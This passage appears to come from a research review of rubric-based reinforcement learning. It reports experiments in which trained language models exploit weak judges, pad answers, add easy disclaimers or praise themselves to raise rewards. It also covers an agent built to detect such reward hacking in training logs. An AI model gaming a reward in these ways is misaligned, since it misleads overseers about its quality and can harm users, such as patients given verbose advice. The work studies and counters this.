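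With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. When the medical run with the weak judge was repeated on larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, they achieved higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points. At least in this range, a more capable policy does not reduce exploitation of a weak judge.

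The rate probably includes some chance variation. The policy writes a new answer at each checkpoint, so a borderline criterion can lose credit and regain it without any learning. Once real progress slows, such criteria make up a larger share of the new credit, which alone could raise the rate. The widening gap between the reward and the panel's score is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on which credit is new. The researchers also trained each configuration only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

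### How judges give undeserved credit

The four main runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave new credit and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described each mistake in one sentence without mentioning the medical or scientific content, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three types. One of their criteria requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. Invented answers to that criterion illustrate each type:

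- The judge accepts part of a compound criterion (36 per cent of cases). The answer mentions the rise in plasma volume but not the dilution.
- The judge treats something unstated as if the answer had said it (35 per cent). The answer says that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge supplies the explanation itself.
- The judge matches too loosely (29 per cent). The answer says only that pregnancy changes the blood.

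In the first type, which made up a third of all cases, the judge accepted one required element and ignored another, even though the grading prompt requires an answer to satisfy every part of a criterion. Rubric writers could avoid some of these mistakes by splitting compound criteria, as PaperBench did, but this wouldn't help with the other two types.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training or between medicine and science. This suggests that the policy wrote more and more text that came close to meeting criteria, rather than discovering one special trick. The weak judge counted many of these near misses as successes. The instruction to describe only the structure of each mistake may also have made the cases look more alike than they were.

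### A signal for when to stop training

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy writes when it has the rubric with how it writes without it:

1. The researchers put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sample 10 answers to each of 300 test prompts.
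2. They calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer with the rubric in the prompt.
3. They calculate the same figure for the same answer without the rubric.
4. They subtract the first figure from the second and average over all the answers.

If the average is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as the policy becomes more likely to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it.

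Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing midway through training, but the reward kept rising almost to the end. In the medical runs with the weak judge, choosing the checkpoint where the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score on a 100-point scale, while choosing the one with the highest reward would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. Both losses are small, so stopping earlier would mainly have saved computing time, with little improvement to the policy.

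In the same test, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science when the model's prompt included the criteria. Without the criteria, the policies trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38. The model could already meet most of the criteria before training, as Optum AI's experiment with GPT-5 also suggested.

Measuring the self-internalization gap requires a rubric but no judge. If the rubric rewards something undesirable, the gap will close as the policy learns to produce it, so it can reveal a weak judge but not a poor rubric.

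### Credit for content that isn't there

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, found a similar split between training reward and panel score with HealthBench's own rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations with GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.4-mini as judge, and graded held-out conversations with a panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, again requiring all three to agree. The reward rose in both runs while the panel's score fell. But the panel also used a different grading prompt, so the judge was not the only difference between the two scores.

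Fan and Yoon read individual verdicts and found many cases of what they call Vacuous Credit, in which a judge credits a criterion although the required information or action is completely absent. In one conversation, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires asking where the patient lives. The policy's response only includes a statement that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge credits the criterion.

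To test how much judges rely on the required content, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit removed everything that satisfied a particular criterion and left the general remarks. The other removed general remarks and left the required content. The training judges then graded the edited answers:

| Judge | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without the general remarks |
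| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Removing the required content therefore made surprisingly little difference. This test complements changing the judge, because it keeps the judge the same and changes the answer in a known way. Some answers may never have contained the required content, since the judge had also given false credit during training. The edit then had nothing to remove, but the credit was still undeserved. The result also depends on GPT-5.5 having removed all the relevant content.

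A single grading mistake can reverse the direction of a GRPO update. Suppose four answers score 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, but the judge gave the first answer 0.20 of its score for content it doesn't contain. That answer is above the mean of 0.525, so training makes it more probable. Without the mistake, it would score 0.40, below the corrected mean of 0.475, and training would make it less probable.

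Fan and Yoon's remedy is to have the judge give three marks for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest mark counts. Between stages of training, their method rewrites unclear criteria and gives more weight to the kinds the policy often fails. A small model also takes a multiple-choice quiz using only the policy's answer, which rewards answers that contain the relevant facts.

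With GPT-5.5 as judge, Qwen3-8B scored 4.2 out of 100 on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench Hard before training, 7.2 after ordinary GRPO and 10.3 after the full method. Dr. GRPO, which changes the algorithm but not the judge, reached 9.7, so most of the gain over ordinary GRPO is possible without the new checks. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, Dr. GRPO did slightly better than the full method. Ordinary GRPO raised the accuracy score, although the panel's score fell during the earlier runs, so rubric training doesn't necessarily make answers worse on every kind of criterion. Each result comes from a single training run.

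### A second judge for an instruction-following run

*Autorubric* describes a check that takes fewer resources, so many groups could run it. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on prompts and expert criteria from AdvancedIF, with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. On 81 held-out validation prompts, the average score from the same judge rose from 0.756 to 0.795, a gain of 0.039. The researchers then generated new answers from the original and trained models and graded them with GPT-5.4-mini. This time the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance with so few prompts.

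The gain was two-fifths smaller with the second judge, but *Autorubric* warns against attributing the difference to judge error, because the answers changed along with the judge. The individual scores support the warning. The trained model scored 0.795 with both judges, and the gain shrank only because the original model scored 0.772 with the second judge instead of 0.756. If the trained model had learned to exploit Gemini's weaknesses, it would probably have scored lower with the second judge.

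The choice of checkpoint could also explain the smaller gain. The researchers reported the best of ten checkpoints, which they chose using the same 81 prompts. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck, so new answers would probably have produced a smaller gain even with Gemini as judge. Using GPT-5.4-mini to grade the saved answers from the first evaluation would have isolated the effect of the judge at almost no extra cost.

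### Planting a known flaw in the judge

In all these experiments, researchers had to infer a judge's flaws from disagreements with other judges. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, who are not the InfiMed-ORBIT team, instead added a flaw of their own. An ordinary judge gave each answer a rubric score, and a second judge checked for one irrelevant feature. The reward was:

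**reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the answer has the feature**

Because the researchers recorded both parts of the reward separately, they could see when the policy began optimizing for the bonus. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset for instruction following, and used Qwen3.5-27B in both judging roles. The four features were particular words or phrases, a warm tone, a fixed format and praise for the answer itself. Testing each feature on both datasets gave eight runs. The researchers dated the start of reward hacking to the step when the bonus made up a noticeable part of the average reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers.

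The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were the warm tone on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench, probably because the policy rarely produced those features there in the first place. The last column gives the final score, measured on HealthBench for policies trained on HealthBench, and on IFBench, another instruction-following test, for policies trained on VerInstruct.

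| Training data | Feature with a bonus | Hacking starts at step | Odds ratio | Final benchmark score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular phrases | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

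The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in answers with good rubric scores than in those with poor ones. Features with a low odds ratio took longer to spread. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good answers, training reinforces it along with the good content, so the policy encounters the bonus sooner. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly. If they are right, the flaws a policy finds first will be those that resemble good work, which are also the hardest for a reader to notice.

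The effect of exploiting a bonus on quality depended on the task. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. Two of the three policies that exploited a bonus still finished above 42.8, so they improved while hacking the reward, though by less than they could have. On IFBench, training without a bonus raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, and all three policies that exploited a bonus finished well below 31.7.

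Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers, largely did not reveal the problem. The policy that had learned to praise itself on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. The Arena-Hard judge may also have favored the self-praise.

These runs are good evidence that the policy finds changes that raise the score without improving quality, the fourth premise of the argument that shared criteria and judges inflate progress. But a bonus of 0.5 is half of a full rubric score, and any answer can earn it, while most natural flaws are probably smaller and less reliable. With a bonus of 0.3, the phrase-based hacking on HealthBench still occurred but started at step 133 instead of 91. The ordinary judge also has flaws. Two of the researchers checked its scores on answers from 24 training steps and differed from it by 0.095 on average, about twice the HealthBench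 gain from training without a bonus. Random errors of that size would mostly cancel out in an average, but systematic ones would not.

The researchers also built an AI agent that looks for reward hacking in training logs. It can read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total reward, but not the separate bonus. The best version compared early and late answers, then narrowed down the point of change. It detected all six cases, and its estimate of that point was off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined each sampled step separately missed three of the six, even when it could read the reward. The planted features leave obvious traces in the text, such as a repeated offer to "feel free" to ask more. The near misses in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs would be much harder to find this way.

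### What a better judge can miss

A trick that earns undeserved credit from both the training judge and the panel looks like real progress. This is a serious possibility in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, because the weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistakes in the same proportions.

It is also unclear whether the panel was much better than the strong training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. The panel members had macro F1 scores of 79 to 81 out of 100, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both fields, and GPT-4o mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The experts might therefore have sided with GPT-OSS-120B in some of the cases where the panel rejected credit it had given. The two training judges differed by only four to five points, yet they led to very different results in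 training. The comparison used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from a policy trained against either judge.

A more capable model isn't necessarily a better judge. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared judges' overall preferences with clinicians'. The frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol matched the clinicians on 66 per cent of pairs, while the much smaller Gemma-4-31B matched them on 76 per cent.

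Even a perfect judge can't detect a gap in the rubric, because it only checks the written criteria. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, the same three frontier models mostly preferred the untrained model's answers when they judged without the rubric.

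## Experiments that change or remove the criteria

To separate the rubric gap from judge error, several research groups have kept strong judges and changed or removed the criteria.

### The same judges with and without a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models from the panel compare two answers to each of 500 medical prompts. One answer came from the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the other from the policy at the end of the run with the strong training judge. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it.

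For the verdicts made without a rubric, each judge saw the two answers in both orders, scored each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, and then gave an overall score. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, whose rubrics the policy had not trained on. The table gives the average scores.

| Quality | Medical prompts: untrained | Medical prompts: trained | HealthBench: untrained | HealthBench: trained |
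| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The reversal is much weaker on HealthBench. Among prompts where both methods produced a clear winner, the judges preferred the trained model on 68 per cent with the rubric and 43 per cent without it.

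The instructions for rubric-free judging probably explain part of the result. Under these instructions, the judge scores factual correctness by the number of errors, so an answer with one or two wrong claims earns a 5 and one with three or four earns a 3. The judge is also supposed to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. On the medical prompts, the average answer had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Answers that met more criteria contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The trained model may therefore make more claims with about the same error rate as before. That is still worse for a patient, who has more false statements to act on, but it doesn't mean the model has lost medical knowledge.

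Judge error made the damage worse. Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one roughly halved the fall in the overall mark in medicine and reduced it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. Even with the strong judge, the trained science policy beat its untrained version in only 37.6 per cent of comparisons judged without a rubric.

### Criteria that reward adding something

To look for a cause, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical prompts by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria reward an answer for including something such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Absence criteria require an answer to avoid something such as false statements or invented eligibility rules. Presence criteria had 90.2 per cent of the weight and absence criteria 8.6 per cent. The split is rough, since "uses clear, jargon-free language"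 counts as a presence criterion.

Training raised the share of presence criteria that the policy met, by weight, from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a health professional, rose most, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. Points for disclaimers are among the easiest to earn, because a model can add one to almost any medical answer.

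This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could be misleading, padded or off the point. The chest-pain rubric, for example, has only one absence criterion.

On HealthBench, presence criteria have 76.1 per cent of the weight and absence criteria 22.5 per cent. The weaker reversal there fits this explanation, but HealthBench also has different authors, and answers to its prompts grew less, from about 2,100 to 3,400 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on rubrics with more absence criteria, so their evidence for this cause is correlational.

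### Higher coverage, less appropriate advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a similar reversal and a series of training runs designed to find its cause. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and rubrics from RubricHub, using GRPO, the usual weighted sum and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They trained three times with each main reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not score answers during training, then graded the policies on HealthBench in two ways.

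The first score, coverage, uses the criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation, and is the kind of score most papers report. The second, appropriateness, uses the consensus criteria, which assess whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. Training used neither set of criteria. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With an 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

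The shortest prompts show how this can happen. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote 10,890 characters and met neither of the two consensus criteria. The first is that a referral must not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The second is that the answer must ask for the missing details needed to tell whether this is an emergency, or give advice for each likely situation.

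The size of the fall depends on the judge. The score fell by 28 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers, by 19 with GPT-5.6-luna, and by 8 with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also agrees imperfectly with physicians, scoring 0.62 on HealthBench's test for judges, slightly below the average physician's 0.65. The direction of the change is more certain. When comparing whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66 per cent of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94 per cent.

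Appropriateness also fell early in training. In a repeat of the experiment with frequent checkpoints, it dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's policies improved before they got worse, but here the first checkpoint was already much worse than the untrained model.

### What a weighted sum pays for

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether easy points can make up for vital ones in real rubrics, as they do in the chest-pain example. It edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed, which required no training run. The table shows the changes, in points out of 100, under the usual sum and two alternatives explained in the next part.

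| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Criteria in blocks | ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

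Under the weighted sum, naming an item raises the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowers it by 0.9, less than the change from a harmless paraphrase. If the two effects are additive, an answer that loses its key advice but names one more item scores more than 6 points higher than the original. Recommending a risky, unnecessary test doesn't lower the score, because no criterion penalizes it.

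Adding correct, relevant but unrequested material raised the reward by 22.7 points, more than adding empty mentions did. The long answers that training produces may therefore consist largely of sound information and still be a poor reply to a worried parent.

### Criteria that must hold together

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five blocks. A block earns its points only if the answer satisfies everything in it:

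**score = (weight of the blocks in which every criterion holds) ÷ (weight of all blocks)**

A block's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs. A criterion that describes a fault holds when the answer avoids the fault. The chest-pain rubric could have two blocks:

| Block | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent action: tells the user to call emergency services (10); does not advise waiting (8) | 18 | holds | fails |
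| Information: lists warning signs (5); asks how long the pain has lasted (5); names risk factors (3) | 13 | fails | holds |
| **Score** | | 18/31 = 0.58 | 13/31 = 0.42 |

Answer A now wins, although no criterion or weight has changed. Answer B loses the 8 points it had received for not advising the user to wait, because it also failed to say whom to call.

The result depends on who sorts the criteria and how. If the question about how long the pain has lasted were in the first block, A would fail both blocks and score 0, and B would win with 8/31. If all five criteria were in one block, both answers would score 0, so comparing them would give GRPO no training signal. When the researchers tried a single block, every answer received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sampled groups.

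Blocks also change what the policy gains by improving on one criterion. If the criteria hold independently of one another, the value of making a criterion more likely to hold is:

**value = the block's share of the total weight × the chance that the rest of the block holds**

Suppose 95 per cent of the policy's responses avoid telling users to wait. Telling users to call emergency services is then worth 18/31 × 0.95, or 0.55, compared with 10/31, or 0.32, under the second of the two ordinary formulas. If only 15 per cent of responses both list the warning signs and ask about the pain, naming risk factors is worth 0.06 instead of 0.10. The reward therefore favours completing a nearly finished block over collecting points from several blocks.

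In the full method, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also rewrites each block as a short description with a failure clause, which names something that voids the whole block, such as delaying urgent care. The training judge then gives one verdict per block. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four blocks: recognising the emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. The block on tests fails if the answer doesn't mention CT scans of both regions. Blocks can therefore require detail that the user may not need, and they do little to make answers short.

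### The sum, the length or the missing criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests three explanations for the fall in appropriateness: the weighted sum lets easy points make up for missed vital ones, the answers are too long, or the rubrics lack criteria for what went wrong. Each row of the table covers one change to the training, except the last, which combines two.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
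| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria in blocks, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
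| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drifting from the starting model | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Weighted sum, one added criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, the same added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Grouping the criteria into blocks without changing their wording recovers 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum lost. Only the aggregation differs, so the sum itself must cause part of the loss. Appropriateness also recovered, by as much as with ProRubric, when the judge read the unchanged list and gave one overall mark, which is the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues describe. A judge that gives a single mark can stop raising it once an answer is good enough, whereas a sum rises with every further criterion the answer meets. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help, presumably because enough easy points can still outweigh them.

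Length alone is a poor explanation, though the evidence against it is less complete than the researchers suggest. Halving the limit made answers 42 per cent shorter and barely changed their appropriateness, but they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. A limit also doesn't train the policy to select what to leave out. In a separate test, the ProRubric and weighted-sum policies had the same limit of 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated ProRubric's medical answers better in 83 per cent of the pairs where it picked a winner, so the policies differ in more than the length of their answers.

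The strong drift penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage rose by less than 2 points. The researchers conclude that the penalty works only by stopping the policy from learning. With ProRubric, a weaker penalty gave a better compromise, with appropriateness at 48.0, coverage at 30.5 and answers of 4,900 characters.

The prompts and rubrics do not cause harm by themselves either. When the researchers trained the model to imitate answers distributed with RubricHub, appropriateness rose to 66.3. This control is more confounded than the others, because those answers were the best of six samples by rubric score and apparently came from a much stronger model.

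An experiment also supports the missing-criteria explanation that Mahmoud and colleagues proposed. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it recovered 8.2 points even with the weighted sum, almost as much as sorting the criteria into blocks. The added criterion made up between a sixth and a third of the new total weight. It also requires nearly the same thing as the consensus criteria, so part of the recovery may come from a closer match between training and test. The researchers leave it out of ProRubric for that reason.

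The two causes seem largely separate, since ProRubric alone recovered 10.8 points, the added criterion alone recovered 8.2, and the two together recovered 17.1. Even with both changes, appropriateness remains 11 points below the untrained model. A policy can still gain by writing more, because points add up across blocks. It is also unclear whether ProRubric's answers are better than the untrained model's. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric in two-thirds of the medical pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 80 per cent.

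### Criteria that lose out as the total rises

A policy can also neglect qualities that the rubric does mention. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts from RubricHub, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. GPT-5.4 sorted the criteria into five kinds: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. While the total score kept rising, the score for communication style stayed flat. Scores on the conciseness criteria, which made up a third of the weight for communication style, fell steadily.

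Xia and colleagues then removed from each kind's score the part that the other kinds' scores could predict. The remainder fell for communication style and factual reliability. The fall in factual reliability doesn't necessarily mean that the answers became less accurate, since the remainder also falls if accuracy improves more slowly than the other scores predict. The fall in the conciseness scores is easier to interpret because it appears in the judge's verdicts without any adjustment.

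The kinds of criteria that rose had much more weight than those that stagnated or fell. Xia and colleagues therefore changed GRPO to compute a separate advantage for each kind and average these advantages with equal weights. Suppose the chest-pain rubric, leaving its penalty aside, has 10 points for urgent action and 13 for information. Answer A leads on urgent action and answer B on information, each with an advantage of +1 on one kind and −1 on the other. Both average 0, so B no longer wins just because information has more points. If the group also includes an answer C that meets every criterion, C beats both.

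The researchers measured the effect on Arena-Hard, which uses no rubric. The untrained model scored 61.8. With the ordinary rubric reward, the policy peaked at 70.8 but averaged only 67.4 over the last third of training, losing more than a third of its gain. With separate comparisons, it averaged 72.5 over the same period. The total rubric score rose just as fast as with the ordinary reward, and the final answers were 13 per cent shorter. On HealthBench, where the training rubrics were more evenly balanced, the improvement was smaller, from 53.8 to 55.7.

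A simpler fix, averaging the raw scores for each kind with equal weights, instead lowered the average to 64.8. Without a common scale, a kind whose scores vary widely dominates the comparison, whatever its nominal weight.

Xia and colleagues also tested a way to cover qualities that the rubric leaves out. Each prompt's rubric contained only two to five of the kinds of criteria they had defined, so they added the score of an ordinary reward model. To avoid rewarding the same quality twice, they kept only the part of that score that the rubric scores could not predict. The resulting policy averaged 79.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with 77.1 for a policy trained with the reward model alone. The small difference suggests that the rubrics missed much of what makes a good chat answer, but the comparison favours the reward model because Arena-Hard also measures overall preference.

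### Where rubric-free judges prefer the trained model

Rubric training evidently improved the chat model in Xia and colleagues' experiment, even though it used the ordinary reward and the test had no rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports gains outside medicine. The researchers trained separate policies for medicine, science, dialogue and writing, all with the weighted sum, and had two judges compare each policy with the untrained model. They also graded the answers on four general criteria: addressing the main request first, fitting the user's situation, avoiding repetition and unhelpful content, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The last column gives the change in that score, out of 100.

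| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna prefers the untrained model | Change on the four criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 66% | 94% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1% | 90% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0% | 1% | +16.0 |

The percentages exclude ties and pairs where a judge's preference changed with the order of the answers. For writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, and the results on the separate criteria were consistent with this. This is strong evidence that training on a rubric with a weighted sum can produce better work, at least as judged by other language models. For dialogue, DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly preferred the trained model, while GPT-5.6-luna did so only narrowly.

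In science, the judges disagreed almost completely about the same policies. The trained model's answers covered more of the relevant points but were far more repetitive. No more than 1 per cent of the trained answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred passed when it judged them only on repetition and unhelpful material. It apparently gave more weight to the extra content than to the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. A rubric-free verdict therefore also depends on how the judge weighs such trade-offs, and either judge alone would have given a clear result, but in opposite directions.

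The editing test explains part of the difference between tasks. Naming an item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine and 2.4 in dialogue, but had no clear effect in writing or science. A typical science criterion might require the answer to derive a threshold energy, and merely mentioning that energy wouldn't satisfy it. Consistent with this, changing only the aggregation helped less in science. Neither blocks with unchanged wording nor a single overall mark recovered more than 3.2 of the 11.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten blocks recovered 7.5.

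This explanation fits writing less well. Adding unrequested material raised the reward for writing by 18.9 points, nearly as much as in medicine, yet the policy improved. The researchers suggest that writing policies may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end, but they leave the question open. People who ask for a story or an essay may also want more text than people who ask about a fever.

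Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, report gains on a much narrower task. Their team at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their marks, and the team turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. These ask whether the query keeps the meaning of the question, names the key entities, is specific enough and is well formed. A judge gives 0, 1 or 2 on each, and the reward blends the result with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer:

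**reward = a × search score + (1 − a) × rubric score**

The team tried rubric shares of 15, 30 and 45 per cent, with nearly identical results. On about 9,000 test questions, searches using the original wording returned a passage with the answer in the top three results 71.9 per cent of the time. Training on the search score alone did not change this figure, and adding the rubric raised it to between 73.6 and 74.0 per cent.

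To check that the policy hadn't just learned to score well with its judge, Bansal and colleagues had another model answer each question from the top three search results. Two judges from other model families then graded those answers without the rubric. The average mark was 0.743 after training on the search score alone and up to 0.755 after training with the rubric. The gain is small, but both judges gave higher average marks with the rubric at all three rubric shares, whether the answers drew on the top three results or the top ten.

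Several features of this task make a rubric harder to exploit here than in medicine. The automatic part of the reward checks whether the search worked and penalises queries longer than 240 characters, so padding brings little benefit. The judges could compare each answer with a known correct one. They saw only an answer that a separate model had written from the search results, not the policy's own text, so the policy could hardly improve their grades except by finding better passages.

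## What human experts find

Language models gave nearly all the verdicts behind the results so far, and two of them reached opposite conclusions about the same science answers. Human experts can provide an independent check by examining the criteria, testing whether the judge applies them as a person would, or comparing a model's answers from before and after training without looking at the rubric. Only the last of these can establish whether the answers improved.

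### Physicians' verdicts on HealthBench

HealthBench's test for judges treats physicians' verdicts as the correct answers, so it is only as reliable as the physicians' agreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed all 60,896 verdicts, each a physician's yes or no on whether an answer meets a criterion. The 186 physicians graded 29,511 answer-criterion pairs, 94 per cent of which had exactly two graders. The graders disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the pairs. Physicians said "met" 77 per cent of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree 35 per cent of the time, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

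Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance of the verdicts among three sources:

| Source | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which physician gave the verdict | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it concerned | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physicians were about equally strict, and some criteria were harder to meet than others, but differences in strictness and difficulty leave 81.8 per cent of the variance unexplained. The statistical model has no term for the answer itself, so the unexplained variance includes both disagreement between physicians and differences they agree about, such as a good answer meeting a criterion that a poor one doesn't. The disagreement rate can be used to estimate the size of each part. With two graders per case, the variance within cases is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11, which is about 60 per cent of the total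 variance. Most of the unexplained variance is therefore disagreement about the same answer, and about a quarter is real differences between answers.

Hardly anything predicted which cases the physicians would disagree on. None of the 300 pairs of medical specialties differed significantly in how often graders disagreed, and removing the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The clearest factor was missing information. Other physicians had tagged many of the prompts by type of uncertainty, and graders disagreed on 28.0 per cent of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or lacked information. They disagreed on 13.4 per cent of cases where medical knowledge itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2 per cent for prompts with no uncertainty. The tags explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

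Disagreement was most common, at 30 per cent, for criteria about seeking context. Some of the largest reported HealthBench gains from training on rubrics were in context awareness, so they involve a kind of criterion that physicians find hard to judge consistently.

These results limit how well any judge can do in HealthBench's test. When two physicians disagree, a judge can match only one of them, so with two graders for every case it could agree with at most 89 per cent of the individual verdicts. GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 falls within the range of physicians' agreement with each other on the same measure, which runs from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the score mainly reflects disagreement among physicians, not a weakness of the model.

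The ceiling doesn't apply to HealthBench scores themselves, because a policy can earn full marks as long as the judge grades the criteria as met, whether or not physicians would agree. But once a policy has satisfied the clear criteria, further gains have to come from borderline ones, so a higher score may mean only that the answers fit how one judge applies the criteria.

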